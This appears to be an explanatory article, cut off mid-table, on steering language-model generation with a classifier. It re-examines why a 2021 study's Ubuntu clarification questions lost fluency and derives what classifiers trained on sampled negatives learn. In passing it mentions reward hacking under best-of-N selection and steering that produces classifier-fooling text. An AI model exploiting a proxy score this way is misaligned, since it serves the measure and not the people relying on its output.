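# Steering text generation with a usefulness classifier trained on sampled negatives: the loss of fluency and its causes

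## How a classifier steers a text generator

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a formal register or usefulness to the reader. One common approach leaves the language model unchanged and adds a classifier, a much smaller model that scores text for the property. As the language model writes, the software uses the score to steer it towards higher-scoring text. The score is a proxy, a number that stands in for a property that is hard to measure. A proxy used to steer a generator in this way is called a steering target.

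Steering a generator with a classifier can make its text less fluent, meaning less grammatical and natural. In *Ask what's missing and what's useful*, Majumder, Rao and colleagues (2021) reported this loss on one dataset but not on another, and suspected that the classifier's training labels were the cause. Judging whether they were right requires some knowledge of what such a classifier learns from and how its score affects the choice of words.

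### Generators and classifiers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software draws one of these at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", then "the" has a probability of 0.77 of coming next. Repeating these steps produces a passage, and the probability of the finished text, written p(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

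The network first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one.

A classifier also ends by converting logits into probabilities, but with far fewer options. For a yes-or-no property a, it computes one logit z from the text x and converts it into a probability, p(a|x) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A logit of 0 gives 50 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 5 gives 99.3 per cent, so the logit can keep rising long after the probability has almost stopped changing.

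### Where the labels come from

The classifier has to learn p(a|x) from labeled examples. The obvious way to get labels is to have people judge the property itself. Majumder and colleagues paid raters to score 5,000 questions about Amazon products for usefulness.

Ratings cost money, so the same team did without them for questions from an Ubuntu technical help forum. They took 2,500 real questions, paired each with the conversation in which someone had asked it, and labelled those pairs 1. They then made an equal number of mismatched pairs, each combining a conversation with a question picked at random from elsewhere, and labelled those 0. The mismatched pairs are sampled negatives, meaning real text labelled "bad" although nobody has judged it. A person wrote the question in each one, so it may be perfectly fluent and only unsuited to the conversation. Some questions, such as "Which version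 are you running?", suit almost any conversation about software. Randomly picking one of these produces a false negative, an example labelled "bad" by construction that a person would judge good.

Generated negatives are texts that count as bad because a model wrote them. A classifier that learns to tell them from human-written text is a discriminator in the strict sense, though many papers use the word for any classifier that steers a generator. Generated negatives can contain broken grammar or repetition, so the classifier can learn to treat these as signs of a bad text. Sampled negatives give it much less opportunity to learn this, because people wrote both the positive and the negative examples.

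### How researchers measure fluency

The direct way to measure fluency is to ask people, but studies ask different questions. Majumder and colleagues asked raters whether a question was grammatically well formed, yes or no. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the steering method PPLM, asked for a score from 1 ("not fluent at all") to 5 ("very fluent"). A sentence that is grammatical but odd passes the first test and may do poorly on the second. Raters often get little guidance. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which develops criteria for grading explanations, found that studies of machine translation almost never gave raters a proper definition of fluency. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) gave fuller instructions, telling raters to look for grammar mistakes that a person would not typically make, and to forgive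 simple sentences and an unfinished last one. Fluency scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the raters answered the same question.

The automatic measure is perplexity, which captures how surprising a text is to a language model. One takes the probability that the model gives to each token, averages the logarithms, reverses the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

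The two tokens "all the" in the example above, with probabilities 0.44 and 0.77, have a perplexity of about 1.7. If every token had a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) compared several systems' completions of rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the originals. Shakespeare's lines averaged a perplexity of 333.8, against 44.3 for the unsteered language model GPT-2, because the scoring model was built for more modern English. Text that repeats one word over and over can also have a low perplexity without being fluent, because it soon becomes easy to predict. Many papers therefore also report the number of distinct words, word pairs and word triples, divided by the length of the text (Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3).

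### The steering formula

Suppose that p(x) is the language model's probability for a text and p(a|x) the classifier's probability that the text has property a. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of texts that have the property: p(x|a) is proportional to p(x) · p(a|x). Dathathri and colleagues start from this product. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, add an exponent to push harder, which gives the general form

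p_steered(x) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)^w

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses this form. It takes the token probabilities of a reward model, which is trained to score answers, and raises them to such a power.

The strength w sets how much weight the classifier has relative to the language model. At w = 0 the classifier has no effect, leaving the original generator. At w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule and gives the distribution of texts with property a. Above 1, it gives a sharpened version of that distribution, which favours the texts the classifier rates highest.

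Suppose a generator can write only two questions. The first is natural, with p(x) = 0.8, and the classifier gives it a 50 per cent chance of being useful. The second is clumsy, with p(x) = 0.2, and the classifier gives it a 90 per cent chance. At w = 1 the steered generator still writes the natural question 69 per cent of the time. At w = 4 it writes the clumsy one 72 per cent of the time, and at w = 10 it writes almost nothing else. More generally, for a text that is a tenth as probable as another to become equally likely after steering, its classifier score must be ten times higher at w = 1, but only 26 per cent higher at w = 10. A classifier can easily make errors of that size, and when w is high those errors decide which text the generator favours.

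Fluency enters the formula mainly through p(x), the language model's probability for the text. If the classifier has learned to score clumsy text lower, p(a|x) also helps protect fluency. Otherwise, only p(x) does, and raising w reduces its relative influence.

### PPLM step by step

Computing the product for every possible text is infeasible, so any practical method has to approximate it. PPLM does so by altering the information the language model has stored about the text so far. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, each layer stores two vectors for every token it has processed, a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines how much weight later tokens give to this one, and the value is the information they take from it. The next prediction depends on earlier tokens only through these vectors, so changing them changes how the text continues without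 altering the model's parameters or the text already written.

For each new token, PPLM begins with a forward pass, in which the language model processes the text so far and computes probabilities for the next token, and the classifier scores the text. Dathathri and colleagues used a single-layer classifier, applied to the average of the language model's internal representations. It had about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model it steered. The score should cover the next token, but the software has not drawn that token yet, and a random draw has no gradient to follow. PPLM therefore feeds in a blend of all candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, although this biases the resulting estimate.

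Then comes a backward pass. It computes the gradient g of log p(a|x) with respect to the stored keys and values, which gives, for every number in them, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the classifier's score. PPLM keeps a correction ΔH to the stored vectors, initially zero, and updates it:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, α is the step size, and the exponent γ controls normalisation. With γ = 1, the paper's setting for sentiment, every step has length α however steep the gradient is. With γ = 1.5, its setting for topics, steeper gradients produce shorter steps. The update runs three to ten times before the model generates each token.

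Dathathri and colleagues warn that, without restraint, this procedure quickly produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text moves into regions of low probability. A fooling example is an input that a classifier confidently assigns to a class although a person sees nothing of that class in it. The warning also applies to classifiers trained without sampled negatives. The sentiment classifier in their experiments was trained on sentences from film reviews that people had labelled. Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Plug and Play with Prompts*, where they used a classifier's gradient to train a prompt, a string of vectors placed before the text. The prompts soon came to fool the classifier at the expense of coherence, so the researchers added a penalty for straying from what the generator would have written without the prompt.

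PPLM has two safeguards of this kind. The first is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered output distribution has moved from the original one. PPLM adds this term to the objective with a weight of 0.01 before taking the gradient, so each step balances raising the classifier score against staying close to the unsteered model.

The second acts after the updates. A new forward pass with the altered keys and values gives a modified distribution p̃ for the next token, and PPLM fuses it with the original distribution p by a weighted geometric mean:

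p_final ∝ p̃^f · p^(1−f)

*Plug and Play Language Models* reports that values of f between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. At these values, fusion only weakly corrects the effect of steering. If steering has raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5, fusion with f = 0.9 gives it a little less than half the weight of a token that had a probability of 0.5 all along. An outlandish token can therefore still be sampled. PPLM then samples from the ten most probable tokens of the fused distribution and repeats the process for the next position.

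As a last step, PPLM generates several whole passages, ten in most of the paper's experiments, and discards those whose average Dist score falls below a threshold, to catch repetition. It then keeps the remaining passages that the classifier scores highest. In the topic experiments, the text could repeat one target word over and over when α was too large, and stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens helped.

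In PPLM, the strength of the steering depends jointly on α, the number of updates, the fusion weight and the number of candidate passages, so no single parameter corresponds to w.

### Other ways to apply the same score

A classifier can also adjust the output probabilities directly, without gradients. Yang and Klein train a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the completed text will have the property, then multiply the generator's probabilities for the 200 most likely next tokens by the classifier's output. Krause and colleagues do much the same but include the exponent, and their method ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM. Best-of-N sampling interferes even less with the generator. As Sriraman and Block (2026) describe it in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, the unmodified generator generates N complete answers and a reward model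 selects the one with the highest score. With a large N, however, the selected answer may be one that the reward model scores too highly, a failure known as reward hacking. The remaining option is to train the generator on the score, which permanently changes its parameters. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising a reward alone drives the generator towards the few texts that score highest, and that in practice fluency and diversity fall.

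With a KL penalty of weight β, the generator that maximizes the training objective is instead proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is log p(a|x), this is exactly the steering formula with w = 1/β. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) describes a soft version of best-of-n that targets a distribution of the same form. Korbak and colleagues count PPLM and weighted decoding, the reweighting of output probabilities, among the approximations to such a distribution, and they conclude that the choice of distribution and the method of approximating it can fail separately. A steered generator may write badly because the classifier gives high scores to the wrong text, or because the method approximates the right distribution poorly.

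The second kind of failure still occurs. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) compares several methods that use one reward model to improve the answers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Another language model graded the answers for helpfulness. Unsteered answers averaged 8.03, and picking the best of 64 raised the average to 8.67. SEA, which follows the reward model's gradient to change the token logits directly, lowered the average to 7.34. Lin and Zhang report that such updates often produce incoherent text.

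## The 2021 study that reported the fluency loss

A clarification question is a request for information that a text leaves out. For example, a shopper may want to know whether a laptop bag also has room for a cooling pad, and a volunteer on a help forum may need to know which driver the other person installed. In June 2021, Majumder and colleagues presented a system at the NAACL conference that was meant to generate such questions and pick the useful ones. They thought earlier systems produced fluent and relevant questions but were weaker at identifying missing information and producing useful questions.

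The team's paper discusses the loss of fluency in three sentences. The loss was a side result of an experiment meant to show that steering makes questions more useful, and the team did not design any part of it to explain the loss.

### From missing information to a question

The Amazon data consist of descriptions of 23,686 electronics products and shoppers' questions about them. The Ubuntu data are chat forum conversations in which one person has a technical problem and another tries to help. The team counted a message in these conversations as a question if it ended in a question mark and had between five and ten messages before it, which they used as the context. This rule is easy to apply, but it would also include questions that clarify nothing, such as someone asking whether anybody is around.

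To find out what a text leaves out, the software compares it with similar texts. It reduces each sentence to a schema, a set of key phrases, each linked where possible to a verb and a grammatical relation. For example, it extracts "gaming laptop" as the object of "hold" from "Will this bag hold a gaming laptop and an iPad?" It then combines the schemas of all laptop accessories into a global schema, dropping rare items and merging near-synonyms such as "OS" and "operating system". Subtracting the text's own schema from the global one leaves the missing schema, which contains what people mention about laptop accessories in general but nobody has mentioned about this one. For a pair of Nikon binoculars, the missing schema included "mounting", "digital camera" and "center focused".

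The generator is BART, a pretrained language model with an encoder that processes an input and a decoder that writes an output. The team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on missing schemas, each paired with the question a person had asked. The fine-tuned model receives only the missing schema, as an unordered list, so the description or conversation can influence the question only through the items on that list.

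Human judges found that this model's questions asked for missing information but were not always useful, so the team added PPLM at test time, using the gradient from a usefulness classifier. For the binoculars, the model wrote "Is it center focused?" without PPLM and "Is it center focused, or do you have to focus each eye individually?" with it.

### The two usefulness classifiers

The Amazon classifier learned from the 5,000 questions that people had scored 0 or 1 for usefulness, and the Ubuntu classifier learned from the 2,500 true and 2,500 mismatched pairs. In their main text, Majumder and colleagues describe a mismatched pair as a question with a random conversation, but in their appendix they describe it as a conversation with a random question.

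Both classifiers have the same very simple form. They look up a vector, called an embedding, for each word, average the vectors and apply one linear layer. For a text of n words with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, a weight vector v and a constant b, the logit is

z = v · (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (1/n) Σ (v · eᵢ + b)

Every word in the vocabulary therefore has a fixed score, v · e + b, and the logit of a question is the average score of its words. Word order doesn't affect the logit, so "Is it center focused?" and "Focused it center is?" get the same value.

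On Amazon, human labels could not have taught such a classifier to penalise scrambled grammar, because its input does not include word order. At most, it could have learned to avoid particular words, such as misspellings, if these appeared more often in questions that people scored 0. On both datasets, sensible word order depended on BART, with help from PPLM's safeguards. If human labels protected fluency, they must have done so by influencing word choice or by producing a gradient that disturbed BART less.

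It is less clear what input the Ubuntu classifier received. Majumder and colleagues write that they trained it on "bags-of-words of questions", which suggests that the input left out the conversation. But mismatched pairs also contain real questions, so a classifier given only the questions could hardly tell the two labels apart. In that case, the gradient that steered the Ubuntu questions would have been mostly noise.

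### What the raters found

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged questions for 300 Amazon products and 150 Ubuntu conversations. Three workers judged, yes or no, whether each question was relevant to the context, whether it was grammatical, and whether it asked for information missing from the context. The scores run from 0 (all no) to 1 (all yes).

| System | Amazon: relevant | Amazon: fluent | Amazon: new information | Ubuntu: relevant | Ubuntu: fluent | Ubuntu: new information |
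|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-Utility | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | – | – | – |
| Transformer | – | – | – | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| BART, given the context | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| BART, given the missing schema | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| The same, steered with PPLM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Questions people asked | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

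GAN-Utility is an earlier system for the same task, introduced in *Answer-based Adversarial Training for Generating Clarification Questions* (Rao and Daumé III, 2019). The team trained the transformer on the task without pretraining.

On Ubuntu, steering lowered fluency from 0.95 to 0.83 while relevance rose from 0.81 to 0.91. On Amazon, fluency went from 0.92 to 0.93.

Workers judged usefulness by choosing the better of two questions shown side by side. They preferred the steered question to the unsteered one from the same model 61 per cent of the time on Amazon and 71 per cent on Ubuntu. They preferred it to the question from BART without the missing schema in 66 per cent of comparisons on Amazon and 85 per cent on Ubuntu. By these judgements, steering improved usefulness more on Ubuntu, the dataset where it damaged fluency.

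### Whether the drop could be chance

Majumder and colleagues test their automatic scores for statistical significance but report no such test for fluency. A rough one is easy to do. Suppose that each of the 150 conversations gives one verdict per system, fluent or not, and that the verdicts are independent. A score of 0.95 then means seven or eight faulty questions, and 0.83 means 25 or 26. The standard error of the difference is

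√(0.95 · 0.05/150 + 0.83 · 0.17/150) ≈ 0.035

The drop in fluency of 0.12 is 3.4 times its standard error, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.05 to 0.19. If steering had no effect on fluency, a difference at least this large would occur in roughly one in a thousand comparisons.

Two of the simplifications probably do little harm. The first treats three workers' ratings of each question as one verdict. An average of three ratings varies no more than a single rating, so this can only overstate the uncertainty. The second treats the two sets of questions as independent, although both systems wrote questions for the same conversations, which calls for a paired test. In the least favourable case for that test, no conversation got a faulty question from both systems, and the drop in fluency is still about three standard errors.

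The assumption that the verdicts are independent is less secure. If a few strict workers judged a large share of the steered questions, the 150 verdicts would contain less information than 150 independent ones. But the drop would remain significant at the usual 5 per cent level unless they contained only as much information as about 50 independent verdicts. That is possible on Mechanical Turk, where some workers do far more tasks than others, but the verdicts would have to be quite heavily clustered by worker.

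The suspicion about labels depends on the difference between the datasets, so it matters whether that difference is also real. By the same calculation, the change in fluency on Amazon lies between a loss of 0.03 and a gain of 0.05. The changes on the two datasets differ by 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.04, so chance is again an unlikely explanation. Steering seems to have reduced fluency on Ubuntu, but little or not at all on Amazon.

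### Labels or dataset

Majumder and colleagues suspect that the usefulness classifier, which they trained with a negative sampling strategy, "contributes to fluency issues". They contrast this strategy with the human labels used on Amazon. Their wording leaves room for other causes, and they did not test the explanation. *User-centric Natural Language Processing*, Majumder's 2023 doctoral dissertation, reprints the study with the same figures and the same sentence about the classifier, and adds no test.

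The trouble is that the labels are only one of many things that differ between the two halves of the experiment.

| | Amazon | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Product descriptions and shoppers' questions | Live technical chat |
| Source of usefulness labels | Ratings by people | True and mismatched pairs |
| Groups of similar texts behind the global schemas | 203 product classes | 26 clusters of conversations |
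| Real questions available per context | 6 on average | 1 |
| Change in fluency after adding the missing schema | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Change in fluency after steering | +0.01 | −0.12 |

Some of these differences are probably unrelated to fluency. For example, having more real questions per context raises automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated question shares with real ones. It doesn't affect whether a worker finds a sentence grammatical.

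The groups used to build the global schemas may matter more. Amazon's catalogue sorts products into narrow categories, such as DSLR cameras. The Ubuntu forum has no such categories, so the team used an algorithm to sort its conversations into 26 clusters by the words they contain. The Ubuntu data has more than 110,000 pairs of context and question, so each cluster must cover a wide range of problems. A missing schema drawn from such a cluster could easily include phrases that have little to do with the conversation, and BART then has to build a sentence around them.

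The ratings partly fit this account. On Ubuntu, replacing the context with the missing schema lowered fluency from 0.99 to 0.95 before any classifier was used, which is a quarter of the total fall to 0.83. The same change made no difference on Amazon. The first Ubuntu drop is only about two standard errors, so it is much less certain than the later one. If the first drop is real, the Ubuntu generator was already more prone to losing fluency than the Amazon one, for reasons unrelated to the usefulness labels. Steering might then have lowered fluency more on Ubuntu whatever data the classifier had learned from. The team also never steered the plain BART model that used the context, so the results can't show whether steering lowers fluency on Ubuntu by itself or only in combination with the missing schema.

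The Amazon system used human labels and the Ubuntu system used sampled negatives, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the text. A clean test would need both kinds of label on one dataset. This would have been easy with Amazon, where the team already had over 100,000 true pairs of product and question. They could have mismatched 2,500 of them at random, trained a second classifier and steered the same generator with it, without paying for new labels. A fall in fluency from 0.92 to around 0.80 would have supported the suspicion that sampled negatives caused the loss. If fluency had not changed, the chat data would have seemed a more likely cause. Collecting human labels for Ubuntu would have allowed the same comparison but cost more.

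The steering may also have been stronger on Ubuntu than on Amazon. Majumder and colleagues give no step size, number of updates or fusion weight for either dataset, and they may have tuned these settings separately. The larger gains in relevance and usefulness on Ubuntu would be consistent with stronger steering, although relevance on Amazon was already 0.97 before steering and could hardly rise. Even with identical settings, the strength could have differed, because the effect of a step depends on the classifier and the generator as well as on the step size.

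On Amazon, the team also tried weighted decoding with the usefulness criterion. It slightly lowered the BLEU score, from 16.87 to 16.23, and raised METEOR, a similar measure that also counts synonyms and word stems, from 17.11 to 17.98. They left this method out on Ubuntu because the usefulness labels there had not come from people, but the same objection applies to PPLM, which they did use there. Good fluency ratings for weighted decoding on Ubuntu, with the same classifier, would have suggested that the fault lay in how PPLM applies the score rather than in the score itself.

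### A drop towards real chat

The steered Ubuntu questions score 0.83 for fluency, the same as the questions that people on the forum asked. Compared with real chat, the odd result is therefore plain BART's 0.99. Majumder and colleagues think that human-written questions score low because they often contain typos and some of their writers are not native speakers. One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the human evaluation was badly set up, since questions by people did no better than those of the baseline systems. A yes-or-no question about grammar favours short, safe sentences over the way people type in a chat room.

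The drop could also mean that steering moved BART away from bland, correct phrasing and towards the way people on the forum write, including their shorthand and typos. BART could write in that style because it had learned from thousands of real chat questions. Some of the other measurements fit this reading. The ratio of distinct word pairs to text length rose from 0.75 to 0.79, closer to the 0.87 of the human questions. The METEOR score rose from 10.78 to 11.65, so the steered questions had more in common with what people had asked.

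But the Amazon results count against this reading. Human-written questions also score 0.83 for fluency there, and steering again brought the variety of word pairs closer to the human level of 0.95, raising it from 0.82 to 0.86, yet fluency did not fall. Generated text can evidently move closer to the variety of human text without becoming less grammatical. It is also hard to see why the Ubuntu classifier would favour the forum's style, since forum users wrote the questions under both of its labels.

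The matching scores may well be a coincidence. Twenty-five questions with typos would produce the same score of 0.83 as 25 garbled ones. A reader could easily tell the two kinds apart, but Majumder and colleagues do not report how many faults were of each kind. Their paper includes one steered question from a conversation about installing graphics drivers, "Can you try rebooting from the start and removing the software after installation?" It has no typos or shorthand and its grammar is fine, but the advice is strange. That looks more like steering disrupting the generator than like the generator imitating chat, though a single example is weak evidence.

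### Length and the meaning of "useful"

Steering also made the questions much longer. On Amazon, the model with the missing schema averaged 6.2 words per question without steering and 12.3 with it. Plain BART averaged 5.6. Majumder and colleagues report a similar trend on Ubuntu but give no figures. The real Amazon questions that people had rated useful averaged 10.76 words and the rest 8.21, so the steered questions were longer than even the useful human ones.

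Longer sentences offer more opportunities for mistakes, which could account for part of the fluency loss. If every word has the same small chance of spoiling a question, a generator with a fluency of 0.95 at 6.2 words would drop to about 0.90 at 12.3 words. That is nearly half of the fall seen on Ubuntu, if lengths there were similar. But the same calculation predicts a fall on Amazon from 0.92 to about 0.85, and the workers gave the longer questions there 0.93. Length may have contributed to the loss on Ubuntu, but it cannot explain all of it unless long chat questions are for some reason harder to write than long shopping questions.

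It is not obvious why steering lengthens the text. The classifier averages the scores of the words, so adding words does not in itself raise a question's score. Words common in long questions, such as "or" and "if", may have acquired high scores because the useful questions in the training data were longer. Once the generator has written "or" after "Is it center focused", it has to continue the question. One of the reviewers noticed that steered questions tended to be longer and asked whether the team had looked into it. The paper gives the average lengths but does not examine the cause.

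If workers tend to judge the longer of two questions more useful, length also explains some of the steered system's usefulness wins on both datasets. Majumder and colleagues did not check for this. Majumder did check for it in a later system, which adds outside knowledge to a chatbot's replies and so makes them longer. Its replies were longer than the competing ones in 49 per cent of the comparisons it won and 45 per cent of those it lost, so length had little effect on the verdicts. A similar check on the clarification questions would show whether length inflated the 61 and 71 per cent figures.

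The same reviewer also objected to the definition of usefulness, arguing that people judge whole questions while the classifier learns about their parts. A question may be useful because of how its elements combine, even if none of them is useful by itself. The reviewer was discussing a classifier trained on schema elements, but the objection also applies to one that averages word scores. For example, "Is it center focused, or do you have to focus each eye individually?" is useful because it asks which of two designs the product has. A classifier that averages word scores has to credit this usefulness to single words such as "eye" and "individually", and will reward those words in any other question, even one that makes no sense. Human labels don't remove this limitation, so the Amazon classifier had it too.

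People also disagreed about what was useful. Agreement between raters on Amazon was 0.0948, on the kind of scale where 0 usually means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Low agreement is common in this task. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), pairs of technical experts picked the best question to ask about a forum post from a list of candidates. At least one of the two chose the question originally asked about the post in 72 per cent of cases, but both did in only 20 per cent.

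The human labels on Amazon were therefore noisy, which makes the comparison with Ubuntu harder to interpret. The Amazon classifier must still have influenced the generator, because the steered questions were twice as long as the unsteered ones and workers preferred them. So BART's questions probably didn't stay fluent on Amazon just because the classifier had learned too little from the noisy labels to steer it.

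## What a classifier learns from sampled negatives

Majumder and colleagues suspected that the sampled negatives damaged fluency, but did not explain how. In theory, a classifier that had unlimited examples and could represent any function would learn from such data to favour unusual sentences, including badly written ones. The classifier in the Ubuntu experiment was so simple, however, that it may have learned almost nothing from its training pairs, which could also have harmed fluency.

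### The logit as a density ratio

Suppose that half of the training examples are positive and half negative. Write p₊(x) for the probability of text x among the positives and p₋(x) for its probability among the negatives. If the training data contain many copies of x, the share of them with a positive label is

s(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x))

Training minimises the logistic loss, which is −log p(a|x) for a positive example and −log(1 − p(a|x)) for a negative one. With σ(z) for the probability that the classifier computes from its logit z, the average loss on the copies of x is

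−s(x) · log σ(z) − (1 − s(x)) · log(1 − σ(z))

The derivative with respect to the logit z is σ(z) − s(x), so the loss is lowest when the classifier's probability equals the share of positive labels. Solving for z gives the best possible logit:

z*(x) = log p₊(x) − log p₋(x)

The classifier's logit is the logarithm of the density ratio, which is how much more probable a text is among the positives than among the negatives. A text that is ten times as common among the positives gets a logit of log 10, or 2.3, and a probability of 91 per cent. A text that is equally common in both groups gets a logit of 0. If negatives outnumber positives by k to one, every logit falls by log k, and the ranking of the texts stays the same. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same formula, including the constant for unequal groups, for classifiers trained to tell true pairs from random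 ones.

The result also holds for learned rewards. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove it for a system in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. A discriminator compares the teacher's answer to a prompt with the student's answer and learns to score the teacher's higher. The score then serves as the student's reward. According to the theorem, the best possible score for an answer y to a prompt x is

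r*(x, y) = log τ(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(x)

where τ is the distribution of the teacher's answers, q is the distribution of the negatives, and c(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt. The proof takes two answers at a time. The loss for such a pair depends only on the difference between their scores, and it is lowest when that difference equals the difference between their log density ratios. One set of scores achieves this for all pairs at once, so it also minimises the total loss. The constant c(x) has no effect on the student, because answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt.

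Neither formula contains a term for quality. The positives and negatives alone determine the score. Ma and colleagues point out that new negatives change the reward itself rather than just adding a constant to it.

The theorem assumes that every answer has some chance of appearing in both groups. This matters for fluency because a garbled sentence may well have no chance of appearing in either. Its density ratio is then zero divided by zero, so the training data do not determine its score. The score depends instead on how the classifier extrapolates from its training text.

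### How the choice of negatives changes the score

With human labels, the positives are the questions that raters called useful and the negatives are the rest. The best logit is the logarithm of the odds that raters call a question useful, so a common question and a rare one get the same score if raters are equally likely to call them useful. According to the appendix to the 2021 study, three raters scored each Amazon question from 0 to 5, and the team labeled a question 1 if its average score was above 3 and 0 if it was below 3. An ideal Amazon classifier would therefore have estimated the odds of an average above 3. But shoppers had written all of the rated questions, so even these labels contained little information about the kinds of mistake that a steered language model makes.

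With random pairings, a positive example is a conversation c together with the question q that someone asked in it, and its probability is p(c) · p(q|c). A negative example combines a conversation and a question that have nothing to do with each other, which has the probability p(c) · p(q). In the ratio, p(c) cancels:

z*(c, q) = log p(q|c) − log p(q)

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of the conversation and the question. It measures how much more probable the question is in this conversation than in the forum as a whole. Its average over true pairs is the mutual information between conversations and questions. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) estimates mutual information this way, using learned density ratios. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) gives the same result for models that match images with captions. One such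 model, SigLIP, learns from separate yes-or-no decisions about pairs, much like the Ubuntu classifier.

Pointwise mutual information measures relevance, and a relevant question is not always useful. In the conversation about graphics drivers, one user said they had installed the Nvidia drivers through the software menu. The question "Did you install the Nvidia drivers from the menu?" would have a high logit because it would be far more probable there than elsewhere, even though the user has already answered it. "Which version are you running?" might help much more, but people ask it in all sorts of conversations, so p(q|c) is hardly larger than p(q) and the logit is close to 0.

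The generator's own outputs can also serve as negatives, with human-written text as the positives. The best logit is then log p_human(x) − log p_gen(x). Steering at w = 1 with the density ratio itself multiplies p_gen(x) by p_human(x)/p_gen(x), which gives exactly p_human(x). This score protects fluency in a way that the other two do not, because if the generator produces a garbled phrase more often than people do, the ratio for that phrase is below 1 and steering makes it rarer.

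In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives type A answers 80 per cent of the time and type B answers 20 per cent of the time, while the student does the reverse. Multiplying the student's probabilities by the density ratios, 4 for A and ¼ for B, corrects them to the teacher's 0.8 and 0.2. At w = 2 the student would overshoot and give type A answers 98 per cent of the time. The score also goes out of date once the student changes, because it depends on what the student used to write.

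### Why a perfect relevance score can harm fluency

The term −log p(q) rewards a question for being improbable in the forum as a whole, whether because it concerns something specific or because it is badly written. Bad writing usually lowers p(q|c) as well. If it lowers both probabilities by the same factor, the logit doesn't change, so a clumsy version of a question scores the same as a well-written one and the classifier doesn't help keep the text fluent. A garbled question full of words from the conversation can even score higher than a fluent one, because it is unlikely in this conversation but far less likely elsewhere, which makes the difference between the two logarithms large.

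Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, ran into this problem with the same objective. Michel Galley later became one of the four authors of the clarification-question study. The 2015 team wanted to cure chatbots of answering everything with phrases such as "I don't know". When they trained a standard model on film subtitles, four stock phrases accounted for 32 per cent of its responses. They therefore chose the response T to a message S by maximising

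log p(T|S) − λ · log p(T)

which at λ = 1 is the pointwise mutual information. The second term worked as an "anti-language model", in their phrase. It penalised fluent responses along with generic ones, and the system could produce ungrammatical text.

To keep responses grammatical, Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words. Those words largely determine how the response continues, so penalising them is enough to avoid the stock phrases. The ungrammatical stretches tended to come later in the sentence, where the message has less influence on the model and the penalty would otherwise dominate. On the subtitles, this version raised the BLEU score from 1.28 to 1.74 and more than tripled the proportion of distinct words. Li and colleagues also had the unmodified model write a list of complete responses, which a second model reranked by how well they predicted the message.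 The responses on such a list are generally grammatical, so the second model has few garbled ones to choose from.

They also remark that, in theory, ungrammatical responses shouldn't be a problem when λ is below 1, because log p(T|S) should penalise them more than the second term rewards them. In practice some escaped. Steering with a density ratio shows how this can happen. If the generator's probability is p(q|c), multiplying it by the ratio to the power w and taking logarithms gives

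(1 + w) · log p(q|c) − w · log p(q)

This ranks questions in the same order as the objective of Li and colleagues with λ = w/(1 + w), which is below 1 however strong the steering. A λ below 1 protects against garbled text unrelated to the context. For such text, p(T|S) is about equal to p(T), so the objective reduces to about (1 − λ) · log p(T), and less probable text scores lower. A λ below 1 doesn't guarantee protection against garbled text that is specific to the context.

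Suppose that only two questions are possible in a conversation, that the generator has learned p(q|c) exactly, and that the classifier has learned the density ratio exactly. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| | Fluent question | Garbled but specific question |
|---|---|---|
| p(q\|c), its probability in this conversation | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| p(q), its probability in the whole forum | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
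| Density ratio | 2 | 50 |
| p(q\|c) times the ratio (w = 1) | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| p(q\|c) times the ratio squared (w = 2) | 0.08 | 1.25 |

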